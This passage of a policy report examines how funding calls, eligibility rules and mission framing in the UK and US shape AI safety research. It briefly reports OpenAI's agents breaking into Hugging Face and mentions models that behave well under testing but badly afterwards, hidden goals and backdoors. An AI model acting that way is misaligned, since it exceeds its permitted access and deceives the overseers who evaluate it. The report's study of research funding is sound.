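# How public funding eligibility rules shape which AI safety research gets done

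## What a funding call decides, and who does AI safety research outside the companies

A funding call is a published invitation to apply for research money, along with the rules applications must meet. Governments distribute much of their money for research projects this way, in AI and in other fields. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of this research. Universities, nonprofits, government institutes and independent researchers on short grants do the rest, and nearly all of that work depends on funding from outside the project.

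Public funders seldom commission a particular study. They publish conditions, and researchers decide whether to meet them. Strictly speaking, an eligibility rule is a condition that an applicant, a subject or a cost must meet before anyone judges a proposal's merit. Scoring criteria and grant terms take effect later, but researchers read them before deciding whether to apply, so they also discourage people from applying.

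### From budget to final report

Public research grants come from government budgets. In the UK, the 2025 Spending Review set aside £86 billion for public research and development over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. According to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had £58.5 billion to spend over that period and gave £38.6 billion of it to UKRI, the country's largest public research funder. DSIT's research and development plans allot £60 million a year to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and also funds outside researchers. That is £240 million over the four years, or about 0.4 per cent of DSIT's budget. In the United States, Congress approves the money each year, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic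 research, makes awards depending on whether funds are available.

Officials at the funder then write the call, sometimes with partners. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research on the safety of systems with machine-learning components, lists four programme directors from three NSF divisions as contacts and describes the programme as based on goals NSF shared with two philanthropic organisations. Anyone who helps draft the call has a great deal of influence, because everyone who comes later works within its text.

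Researchers then apply, usually with an organisation such as their university as the formal applicant. Many funders ask for a short expression of interest first and a full proposal only from those they shortlist. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes this sequence for its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. Staff shortlist within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks revising their proposals with a "research sponsor" from the institute, and a decision follows within four weeks of the full application. Conversations with the sponsor can bring a funder's preferences into a project even if no written rule states them.

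Funders reject some proposals before reviewers see them. NSF warned that it would return without review any Safe Learning-Enabled Systems proposal that did not include all four required sections under their prescribed headings. Outside experts assess the merit of the remaining proposals, but they usually advise rather than decide. At NSF, a programme officer weighs the reviews and makes a recommendation, which a division director accepts or rejects.

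Winners sign an agreement and are paid on the funder's terms. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their milestones, so grantees have to cover their costs first. They also report against financial and other measures and attend regular progress meetings with the institute.

This process involves four kinds of rules. Applicant rules determine who may compete. NSF took proposals only from US colleges, universities and research-related nonprofits. Scope rules determine which research questions qualify, and NSF used them to exclude work on securing AI systems against adversaries. Award criteria are the standards reviewers use to score or pass eligible proposals. Grant terms set the amount, the duration and what the money may buy.

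A researcher reads each of these rules before deciding whether to write a proposal, and some weeks later an official or reviewer applies the rules to the proposals that arrive. Funders keep records of the proposals they reject but not of the ones researchers never wrote, so the effect of a strict rule is hard to see from the funder's own files.

### Two programmes

Two programmes, one American and one British, show these rules at work on AI safety in particular.

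NSF posted the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call on 27 February 2023, with deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. It planned to spend $20 million, split evenly between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, equal to a quarter of the planned total, for NSF to pass on to researchers through the programme. In the first round, NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9 million, all to universities or their research institutes.

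The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, described a £15 million fund offering grants typically between £50,000 and £1 million, with expressions of interest due by 10 September. Governments, philanthropies and companies backed the fund. Early supporters included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, and the total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

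The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most one application in eight passed the first stage, while three in five shortlisted proposals were funded. Most applicants were therefore rejected on the basis of a short expression of interest, and the published timetable allowed one week for assessing these. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined full proposals only after that cut.

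In the same announcement, the AI Security Institute promised another round in the summer. On its *The Alignment Project* page, as of August 2026, the institute says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, so anyone who had started a proposal for the second round could not submit it there. The institute does expect to run other academic grants.

### How a rule changes research

A rule can act on research by exclusion, by selection among applicants, by redirection or by relabelling.

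Exclusion removes a person, a subject or a cost from the competition. For example, a call open only to universities would exclude a three-person nonprofit, even one with a worked-out test for deception in AI models. Selection happens among the people who apply. If reviewers had to give half their marks for mathematical guarantees, a team with a theorem would beat one proposing to interview nurses about diagnostic software.

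Redirection means moving to a different research topic because a funder offers money for it. For example, a roboticist who had meant to study grasping might spend three years teaching robots to recognise unfamiliar surroundings. Relabelling means describing existing work in a funder's terms without changing the work. A professor might retitle a long-running image-recognition project "safe perception" while the students carry on with the same experiments.

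Relabelling need not be dishonest. Someone who has studied for years how classifiers fail on unusual inputs may have been doing safety research all along and merely have learned the funder's word for it. But anyone judging a programme afterwards will find it hard to tell relabelling from redirection, where researchers actually change what they work on. Both increase the number of "safety" papers, and they look much the same in titles, abstracts and keyword counts.

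Funders usually hope to pay for additionality, meaning research that would not happen without the grant. The AI Security Institute asks for this openly in the Challenge Fund, where proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is sensible to ask, but the answers are weak evidence because every applicant has a reason to say that their research depends on the grant.

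### Who does the work

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The AI Security Institute's description adds that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. The field extends beyond computer science. The Alignment Project's grantees include economists at Yale and MIT, who study how rules, incentives and information could keep an AI system's behaviour within limits. Evaluation research measures what AI systems can do, how they behave and what risks they pose. AI ethics research deals with fairness, rights, accountability and other social effects.

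These areas overlap. One of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards went to a team at UCLA and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign for checking and enforcing safety constraints on generative AI. The expected benefits in NSF's summary include preventing bias and discrimination and aligning AI systems with human values. A reader could file the project under ethics or alignment, and its assessment methods would fit under evaluation, so how a funder defines these areas matters to projects like this one.

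Universities work on all of it. They hold the NSF safety awards and do much of the ethics research. For example, NSF and philanthropic partners have funded a teaching module on generative AI ethics at Michigan State University and work on responsible AI in the American food system at the University of California, Davis. Public calls suit universities well because a professor has a salary, students and a research office that knows how to submit a federal proposal.

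Specialist nonprofits rely more on philanthropy. Redwood Research studies AI control, meaning ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Epoch AI tracks and benchmarks AI progress. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. The principal supporters listed in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* are three philanthropic funders, a university think tank and a fund supported by the AI companies' industry body, with no government agency among them.

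Government institutes do their own research as well as funding other people's. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a comparable place in the US government, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A government institute's own scientists do not need to win funding through a call, but they depend on what the department budgets for the institute.

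Independent researchers have the least secure position. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the organisers of a new funding platform, argues that the established funders suit larger grants and people already in their networks, and that many smaller projects fall below their threshold. The organisers had a platform to promote, but the demand was real. Their first round drew 581 applications and funded 33 projects at about $30,000 each, according to Manifund's regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

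The supply of small grants is also shifting. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, then 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over some kinds of work, including grants to individuals. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, is now supplying small grants instead, and has made 1,276 worth $9.15 million in total, an average of roughly $7,000. Fellowships such as MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp offer another way into the field by pairing newcomers with experienced mentors. Garg compiled the projects on offer at these four in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

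### How much money there is, and whose

No single figure covers all spending on AI safety, and the available ones count different things.

| Money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (DSIT) | £60 million a year, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | The whole institute, not only its grants |
| Alignment Project (AI Security Institute) | £27 million, first round | Grants from public, philanthropic and company money together |
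| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20 million, fiscal years 2023 and 2024 | Planned grants |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Commitments to technical safety, security and building the field, some spread over several years |
| Thirteen funders in the bulletin (Manifund) | About $570 million in 2025; about $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | The sum of the listed estimates, with some money counted twice |
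| Nvidia's pledge to UK research (Manifund) | $250 million over five years | Computing power at a stated value, not cash |

Even a single funder's total depends on the counting method. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments at $351 million. Manifund's bulletin puts them at $409 million because it adds up two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. The bulletin's figures for many smaller funders are only best guesses.

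Still, such differences are too small to close the gap between public and philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are more than ten times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Public money is more plentiful for AI in general. The UK government's announcement *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts UKRI's direct commitment to AI at £1.6 billion over four years, nearly seven times what the AI Security Institute will receive in that time.

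In the United States, NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, working with CAISI, are offering new public money for safety topics through a joint programme called AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge* page lists interpretability (understanding how a model works inside), control and robustness against attack among the programme's research areas. The round open in autumn 2026 offered US universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

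Public calls matter more than their share of the money suggests, because much philanthropic money is awarded without a call. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, and several other large funders in Manifund's bulletin don't accept unsolicited proposals or rarely answer them. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. The Alignment Project scheduled eight to ten weeks between its first deadline and a decision, but researchers could apply without having met anyone running it.

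AI companies support outside researchers too, often in kind. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its product Tinker, for safety research on models with downloadable weights (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023. It has distributed most of the money and appears to be winding the fund down. These sums exclude the companies' spending on their own safety teams, for which there is no reliable public total.

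The fortunes of AI companies also affect philanthropic funding. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Redwood depends on grants from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Berger's figure is a projection and covers giving to all causes. Coefficient Giving's money now comes mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz, so the dependence on AI companies' fortunes that Stan describes applies more to the growth safety nonprofits are planning for than to their existing grants.

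## Stating the mission: safety, security or competitiveness

Before officials draft a funding call, someone in government has to decide what the money is for. Mission framing is the purpose a funder publicly states for its money, such as safety, national security or economic competitiveness. It usually takes a sentence or two near the top of the call, and researchers in a hurry may skip it.

A team that wants to build a tool for finding hidden goals inside a language model would describe the project differently to different funders. To a safety funder, the team would offer to catch goals the model had picked up by accident during training. A security funder would rather pay to catch backdoors, which are concealed triggers planted by an attacker. To a funder interested in competitiveness, the team might promise AI products reliable enough for hospitals to buy. The first few months of work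 could be identical whichever funder paid. By the second year, the test cases and collaborators would differ, and a team with security funding might have stopped looking for goals that no attacker had planted.

### How a purpose reaches a proposal

The choice of agency probably matters most, because each agency has its own legal remit, staff and reviewers. Applicants to AI Forge, for example, have reason to think about military uses because DARPA helps run it.

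In the United States, the White House also tries to steer all the research agencies at once. Its science and budget offices send them memos setting research priorities for a coming budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the budget director, wrote the latest memo. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) covers fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

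Programme officers put an agency's purpose into practice when they answer applicants' questions and choose reviewers. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to give these officers "genuine discretion to define technical problems" and to recruit more of them from business and philanthropy for limited terms. An officer with that discretion could apply the administration's purpose strictly or loosely, and applicants might have to talk to the officer to find out which.

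Reviewers apply the stated purpose as a criterion. The same memo recommends that the criteria for access to federal research facilities weigh "commercial urgency alongside scientific merit". A reviewer given that instruction would tend to favor a fault detector for a product already on sale over a proof about systems that nobody has built yet, even if the proof were better science.

Applicants word their proposals to suit the funder's stated mission, which is easier than changing the research itself because they can rewrite an opening paragraph in an afternoon but would need years to build a new research programme. Political officials can also intervene after an award, as they did in the NSF grant terminations of 2025. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) traces those terminations partly to the White House.

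### Firearm research under health and justice agencies

Gun injury research offers a useful comparison because American agencies with quite different missions have funded it. In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected papers and grant records linked to five federal agencies. Three are health agencies: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. The other two are NSF and the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the main research agency of the Department of Justice.

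The team searched three literature databases in April 2023 and left out case studies, editorials and literature reviews. Four investigators read the full texts and recorded which funders each paper acknowledged. The abstract mentions only the years 2020 to 2022, but the comparison of topics covers papers from 1985 onwards.

| Type of injury studied | Health agencies (470 papers) | NIJ (60 papers) | NSF (18 papers) |
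|---|---|---|---|
| Community violence | 285 (60.6%) | 39 (65.0%) | 14 (77.8%) |
| Suicide | 269 (57.2%) | 4 (6.7%) | 6 (33.3%) |
| Unintentional injury | 106 (22.6%) | 3 (5.0%) | 2 (11.1%) |
| Domestic violence | 26 (5.5%) | 3 (5.0%) | 0 |
| Mass shootings | 5 (1.1%) | 4 (6.7%) | 3 (16.7%) |

A paper could cover several types of injury, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent. The gap on suicide is far too large to be due to chance. The gap on mass shootings is also statistically significant, but it rests on five health-funded papers and four NIJ-funded ones, and changing a couple of coding decisions could shrink it considerably. The agencies did not differ significantly on community violence, the largest topic for every funder.

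The health percentages are based on 470 papers, although the published table heads that column with 526. The larger number is probably the count of distinct papers in the whole sample, because the counts by type of funder (470, 60 and 18) add up to 548, and subtracting the 22 papers that acknowledged two types leaves 526. If so, the table's figures on study design have a problem, because the health column there also adds up to 526 and may cover the whole sample. Lin and colleagues' finding that health agencies were more likely than the NIJ to fund experiments therefore deserves less confidence than the one on suicide.

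Even the suicide result does not prove that a funder changed what anyone studied. A psychiatrist with hospital data on suicide attempts would naturally apply to the NIH, and a criminologist with police records to the NIJ. Either could have chosen the subject years before seeing a call for proposals. The study has no rejected proposals to compare with the funded ones, and it does not follow researchers from one agency to another. The Dickey Amendment of 1996 also complicates the comparison, because it held back firearm research funding at the health agencies for two decades while the NIJ continued to fund it. Showing redirection would require evidence that the same researchers changed topic when the available funding changed.

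That distinction might not matter to a government choosing between the agencies, though. If it moved $10 million from the NIH to the NIJ and every researcher kept to their subject, fewer suicide researchers would have grants. Selection alone can change the mix of research a country gets. Similarly, moving an AI safety budget from a science agency to a security agency could reduce research on some topics even if no researcher switched subjects.

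### Defence money and computer science

In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded a great deal of American computer science with few conditions. Its computing office, which J.C.R. Licklider set up in 1962, gave large grants to a handful of laboratories and largely let their leaders choose what to work on. The results included time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once; Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own routes; and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. People who defend military funding of universities usually cite these years.

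In November 1969, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield wanted civilian agencies such as NSF to support basic research instead. A year later Congress required only a potential relationship, as judged by the Secretary of Defense, but ARPA's staff still had to be ready to justify projects in military terms.

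In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and NSF took over its university materials laboratories. Over the decade DARPA moved its AI money towards projects with fixed targets. For example, a five-year programme that began in 1971 aimed to build a system that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary.

It is hard to tell how much of this the amendment caused. Military research budgets were under pressure during the Vietnam War, and AI researchers had missed some of their own forecasts. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, also pressed for practical military results. The strict wording lasted only a year, so it may have mattered more as a warning about what Congress would tolerate than as a rule.

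In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examine how military purposes enter AI funding calls. They took 46,175 calls from the federal grants website and kept those from the Defense Department, which left 7,187 documents issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They used software to search the collection, find repeated editions of the same call and sort passages by topic, then read selected calls closely.

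Many of the calls for "basic research" were tied to military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research but requires a link to long-term national security needs. An Army programme for historically Black colleges asks for work on laser sensing and mentions artillery targeting as a possible use. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets academics think of their work as unconnected to war while they learn to frame problems as the military would.

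They also describe a recurring device they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a method's success, point out that it fails under realistic conditions and ask for research to close the gap. Those conditions are usually military. A researcher who agrees keeps the method but adopts the military's version of the problem.

Researchers also influence funders. Funding calls follow academic fashion, from control theory in the late 2000s to network science around 2012 and then to AI. In successive versions of a 2013 call for social science, officials changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular with computer scientists at the time. Someone who found both terms in a successful proposal could easily misjudge whether officials or researchers had led.

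Widder and colleagues interpreted what officials asked for. They chose examples to illustrate an argument and did not estimate how common each pattern is or examine the awards, so their study cannot show how many researchers changed their plans. Defenders of military funding can also fairly reply that Licklider's grants had a defence purpose on paper but still paid for open-ended work that civilians everywhere now use.

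A scientist may have a free choice of problems and still produce what an army wants. The disagreement is over whether the research would have looked much the same with a civilian funder. The early ARPA record is suggestive at best, since we can't know what NSF would have funded in its place in the 1960s. Widder and colleagues cite research on natural language processing, which found that the field changed when the Defense Department moved from "patient" funding to a culture of benchmarks. The funder and its mission stayed the same while the terms changed, so a mission statement alone is a poor guide to how narrow the research will be.

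A military mission also leaves room for work that safety researchers would recognise. Funding calls from 2017 and 2018 criticised deep learning for its "crippling fragility", and several barred proposals that relied on deep learning. In May 2022, DARPA called for learning systems that operators could justifiably trust. Armies want their systems to behave predictably, and some of the resulting methods would be useful in hospitals. But DARPA wanted trustworthy systems for surveillance, logistics and command, which offered little to researchers worried about the effects of such systems on civilians.

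### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

On 14 February 2025 the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so researchers who study bias could expect little funding from it afterwards.

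Alignment researchers did much better. Officials presented the £5 million Challenge Fund, the first and a small one under the institute's new name, as serving safety, security and growth. Raywood, in *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, on resilience against misuse and "human oversight over autonomous systems". Almost anyone would call the latter a safety topic. The minister, Feryal Clark, spoke of protecting infrastructure, removing barriers to adoption and boosting productivity.

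The much larger Alignment Project followed in July, so British public funding for alignment did not end with the February announcement. It is impossible to say whether alignment would have received still more under the old name, and some of the project's money came from philanthropies and companies with their own purposes.

The US AI Safety Institute changed in two steps. In March 2025 the journalist Will Knight reported in Wired that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, had sent a revised agreement to members of its research consortium. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", giving economic competitiveness as one reason. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the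 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks still included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The consortium agreement was not a grant, so revising it took no research money from anyone. But the revision went well beyond a change of name, because it altered what a government body asked its partners to work on. The report is evidence that the request was made, but not of how the members responded. They included companies and universities with their own budgets, so they could have continued fairness research elsewhere.

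Officials in both countries kept dangerous-capability testing but moved away from fairness, although the Americans kept one kind of bias on the list. The new names have been a poor predictor for technical safety research, as CAISI's part in AI Forge shows.

### Three White House memos

The research priorities memos allow a closer comparison because they are all addressed to the same agencies. Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023) describes the Biden administration's memo. Vought and Kratsios wrote the two later memos, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (2025) and the 2026 memo.

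| Budget year and date of memo | Main purpose given for AI research | Safety-related concerns and topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (August 2023) | "Trustworthy" AI | Threats to safety and security, privacy, civil rights, democracy and economic opportunity |
| 2027 (September 2025) | American leadership in critical technologies | Interpretability, controllability, steerability, robustness against attack, security and evaluation |
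| 2028 (July 2026) | Faster scientific discovery | No mention of AI safety, alignment, interpretability or AI evaluation |

The middle row is surprising. Vought and Kratsios wrote about American dominance and complained of "woke ideology" in earlier research spending, but they also gave agencies a list of topics that would fit an interpretability research proposal. They dropped the social harms included in the 2023 memo, but combined competitiveness and technical safety with little apparent conflict.

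The 2026 memo also drops the technical topics. It emphasises the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought say the mission should avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". They ask agencies to prefer work that industry is unlikely to do by itself.

Officials could use that test to argue for or against funding alignment research, and the memo does not settle which is right. AI companies employ large safety teams, so one official might conclude that the field has enough private money. Another might reply that companies have little reason to publish work that would slow their own products, so a government should pay for it.

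Some safety research could still fit under the memo's other headings. The priorities for mathematics and computer science include optimisation, control and uncertainty quantification (measuring how far to trust a model's output). The robotics mission calls for reliable operation in real-world environments. A team that proves limits on a robot's behaviour could easily cite the memo, but one that studies deception in chatbots would have to interpret it loosely.

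This omission is not itself a funding cut. The memo guides budget requests for a year that has not begun, and agencies need to follow it only "as appropriate". AI Forge was still offering money for safety topics in autumn 2026, after the memo came out. The first real evidence of whether funding will be cut will come from the agencies' budget requests for 2028 and the calls that follow.

NSF adopted the new language quickly. On 17 August 2026, less than four weeks after the memo, it released 12 calls worth over $1.5 billion and presented them as serving the memo's foremost goal, foundational research. NSF was probably already preparing the calls or knew roughly what was coming, since four weeks is very little time to write a dozen from scratch. Some of the changes are still substantial, including a mix of long awards and rapid short ones.

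In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, a September letter to researchers, the agency's acting head, Stone (2026), wrote that "Our core mission has not changed". Stone also announced that NSF was consolidating its calls and would ask industry to share the cost of some applied programmes. These changes matter more to a researcher planning a proposal than the statement about the mission. Consolidation could remove the specialised calls through which a small field such as AI safety finds its reviewers, or it could let the field compete for larger sums. No awards are available yet to show which.

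### An order to say "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term has the same legal definition as the old one, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

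Agencies have switched unevenly from "AI" to "superintelligence". Top NASA officials have pushed staff to speed up changes to communications and digital systems, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026). NIST's AI topic page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The Energy Department announced 12 research projects under the new term, but half of them still have "AI" in their names, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

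So far, the change at NSF, the main public funder of academic AI research, looks like pure relabelling. NSF says on its *Super Intelligence* page that it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s". The page's "Find funding in SI" link runs a search for "artificial intelligence". The Presidential AI Challenge, a school competition that NSF supported, has returned for a second year as the Presidential SI Challenge. None of this changes who may apply for a research grant or what the grant may pay for.

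The new term creates a problem for safety researchers in particular. In their field, superintelligence has long meant a system that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every subject, and some of them study how people could keep control of such a system. Under the order, the term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, including a program that recommends films. If an agency issued a call on "super intelligence safety", applicants could not tell from the title whether the agency wanted work on future systems that surpass human minds or on the software a bank uses today.

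A change in the law could have more serious effects. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition for Congress and say whether it should replace the existing one for AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, programmes that rely on the statute might have to exclude projects they now accept. That looks unlikely for now. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as guaranteeing that from next year Congress will keep the term for models at or near actual superintelligence.

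Researchers who need federal grants may replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their applications before Congress acts, since the change is easy to make and Trump has called people who still use the older term the enemy. A keyword count of awards would then show AI research falling sharply and super intelligence research rising sharply after September 2026, even if every laboratory had continued the same work.

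## Defining which research questions qualify

Once a funder has settled on a purpose, its officials write the scope of the call. In a narrow scope, they describe a particular problem and sometimes the method. In an open one, they give a general aim and let applicants choose the problem. Most calls fall in between.

A funder might worry that an AI model will behave well during tests and badly afterwards. It could call for a tool that reads a model's internal activity and detects when the model has recognised a test. A few dozen research groups might be able to apply, most of them already working on something similar, and reviewers could compare their proposals directly. But if the funder had picked the wrong method, it would spend the whole budget on it. The funder could instead invite any research that makes AI systems more trustworthy. Cryptographers and psychologists might then apply with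 ideas nobody at the funder had thought of. Many other applicants would describe projects they already planned to do as research on trustworthiness, and reviewers would have to rank very different kinds of work, such as a theorem and a survey, against each other.

Whether a funder should specify research problems or let applicants propose them depends largely on who knows more about where progress is likely. A government institute that tests unreleased models may have seen failures that academic researchers have not, and it can reasonably ask for work on those. A funder that is new to the field is more likely to specify an outdated problem.

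### Open and specified topics at the US Air Force

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence on this choice. It covers the US Air Force's part of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that pays small firms to develop new technology. Air Force officials had traditionally written very specific topics for the programme, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018 they also ran open topics, under which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

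The Air Force judged both kinds of proposal the same way. Evaluators gave independent scores for the technology, the team and the commercial prospects, and officials funded the highest-ranked proposals first until the money ran out. Firms that barely won probably resemble firms that barely lost, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before, and the researchers followed them until early 2023.

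| Outcome | Increase in probability from winning an open award | Increase relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 11.4 percentage points | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | 12 percentage points | 178% |
| At least one patent | 8.9 percentage points | 79% |
| A patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 7 percentage points | 194% |

Winning an award on a specified topic had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did make a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards. Policymakers consider this a fault because some firms rely on the programme for income without ever selling anything. The open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine months, so extra money can't explain their success.

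The open topics attracted a somewhat different set of firms. Among open applicants, 9.7 per cent already had venture capital, compared with 2.3 per cent of applicants to specified topics. Open applicants were also more likely to hold patents and to be based near San Francisco, Boston or New York. Perhaps the open topics did better simply because more promising firms applied.

Howell and colleagues found that the advantage of open awards remained when they controlled for the firms' age, size and type of technology, and that it also appeared among firms that had previously applied to specified topics. They then used software to estimate how specific each traditional topic was, and found that winning did increase patenting where the topic was looser. That result is probably the most useful one for someone drafting a call, because it suggests that loosening a topic could help even without opening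 it completely. But it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because officials did not choose at random which topics to write loosely.

The military contracts in the table may be for technology other than what the Air Force first paid for, because the researchers could link contracts to firms but not to projects. Rathje also worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in making its reform look good, but Howell and colleagues have since published the study in a leading economics journal.

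Academics, like these firms, know better than a funder what they could build or discover, and a call that specifies too much wastes that knowledge. But Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked partly because firms could adapt a product they were already developing for private customers, then show investors that the military might buy it. A mathematician has no such product or investors, and a patent would be a poor measure of success for a proof about AI oversight.

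The Air Force was also happy to pay firms to repurpose existing work. An AI safety funder might be less happy to pay a professor for the same thing, since the professor could just be relabelling existing work as safety research. For these reasons, the effect sizes do not carry over to academic alignment research, though the warning about overly specific topics probably does.

### What NSF asked for in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

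In its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, NSF let applicants choose fairly freely which system to study but was strict about the kind of safety argument they had to make. Its examples came from medicine, criminal justice, vehicles and finance, and it also accepted work on general-purpose models that others later adapt.

Every applicant had to define end-to-end safety for the system, either mathematically or by an empirical standard, and identify the assumptions about the environment under which the system would stay safe. Applicants also needed an automated, partly automated or interactive technique for establishing how far the system had the promised properties. They had to plan how to validate that technique through simulation, prototypes and work with real systems, which could be small-scale. NSF would return a proposal for more than $800,000 without review unless the plan included experiments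 on an actual learning-enabled system.

A team working on a delivery robot could meet these requirements fairly easily. It might define safety as never coming within half a metre of a pedestrian, assume that pedestrians move no faster than a sprinter and that the cameras are clean, and test a small robot in a car park. A chatbot team would have more difficulty. If it defined safety as never helping anyone build a weapon, it would have to specify what counts as help, and the "environment" would include anything a user might type. An empirical standard, such as a maximum failure rate on a large set of generated conversations, would be more realistic, and NSF did allow one.

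NSF also excluded projects that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing matters such as robustness or uncertainty, projects that studied a learning-enabled system without also studying its safety, and projects that offered safety mainly as a by-product of better ordinary performance. The last exclusion is a sensible guard against relabelling, because almost anyone who makes an image classifier more accurate could claim to have made it safer.

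The remaining exclusion covered research on securing systems against adversaries. Under this rule, a study of how a self-driving car copes with a muddy stop sign would qualify, but a study of how it copes with a sticker that an attacker has put on the same sign probably would not, even though the technical methods could be much the same. One of the first winners, a University of Virginia team, had "adversarial scenarios" in its project title, but these scenarios came from a testing program that finds rare but realistic traffic situations in which the car's software fails, not from a human attacker.

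### The first 11 awards

NSF summarised each of the first-round projects in a sentence or two when it announced the $10.9 million in awards.

| Institutions | Subject of the project | System studied |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | A supervisor that monitors a robot's actions and intervenes | Robots and vehicles |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Learning to cope with unexpected changes and obstacles | Autonomous systems |
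| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Feeding experience after deployment back into design | Robots |
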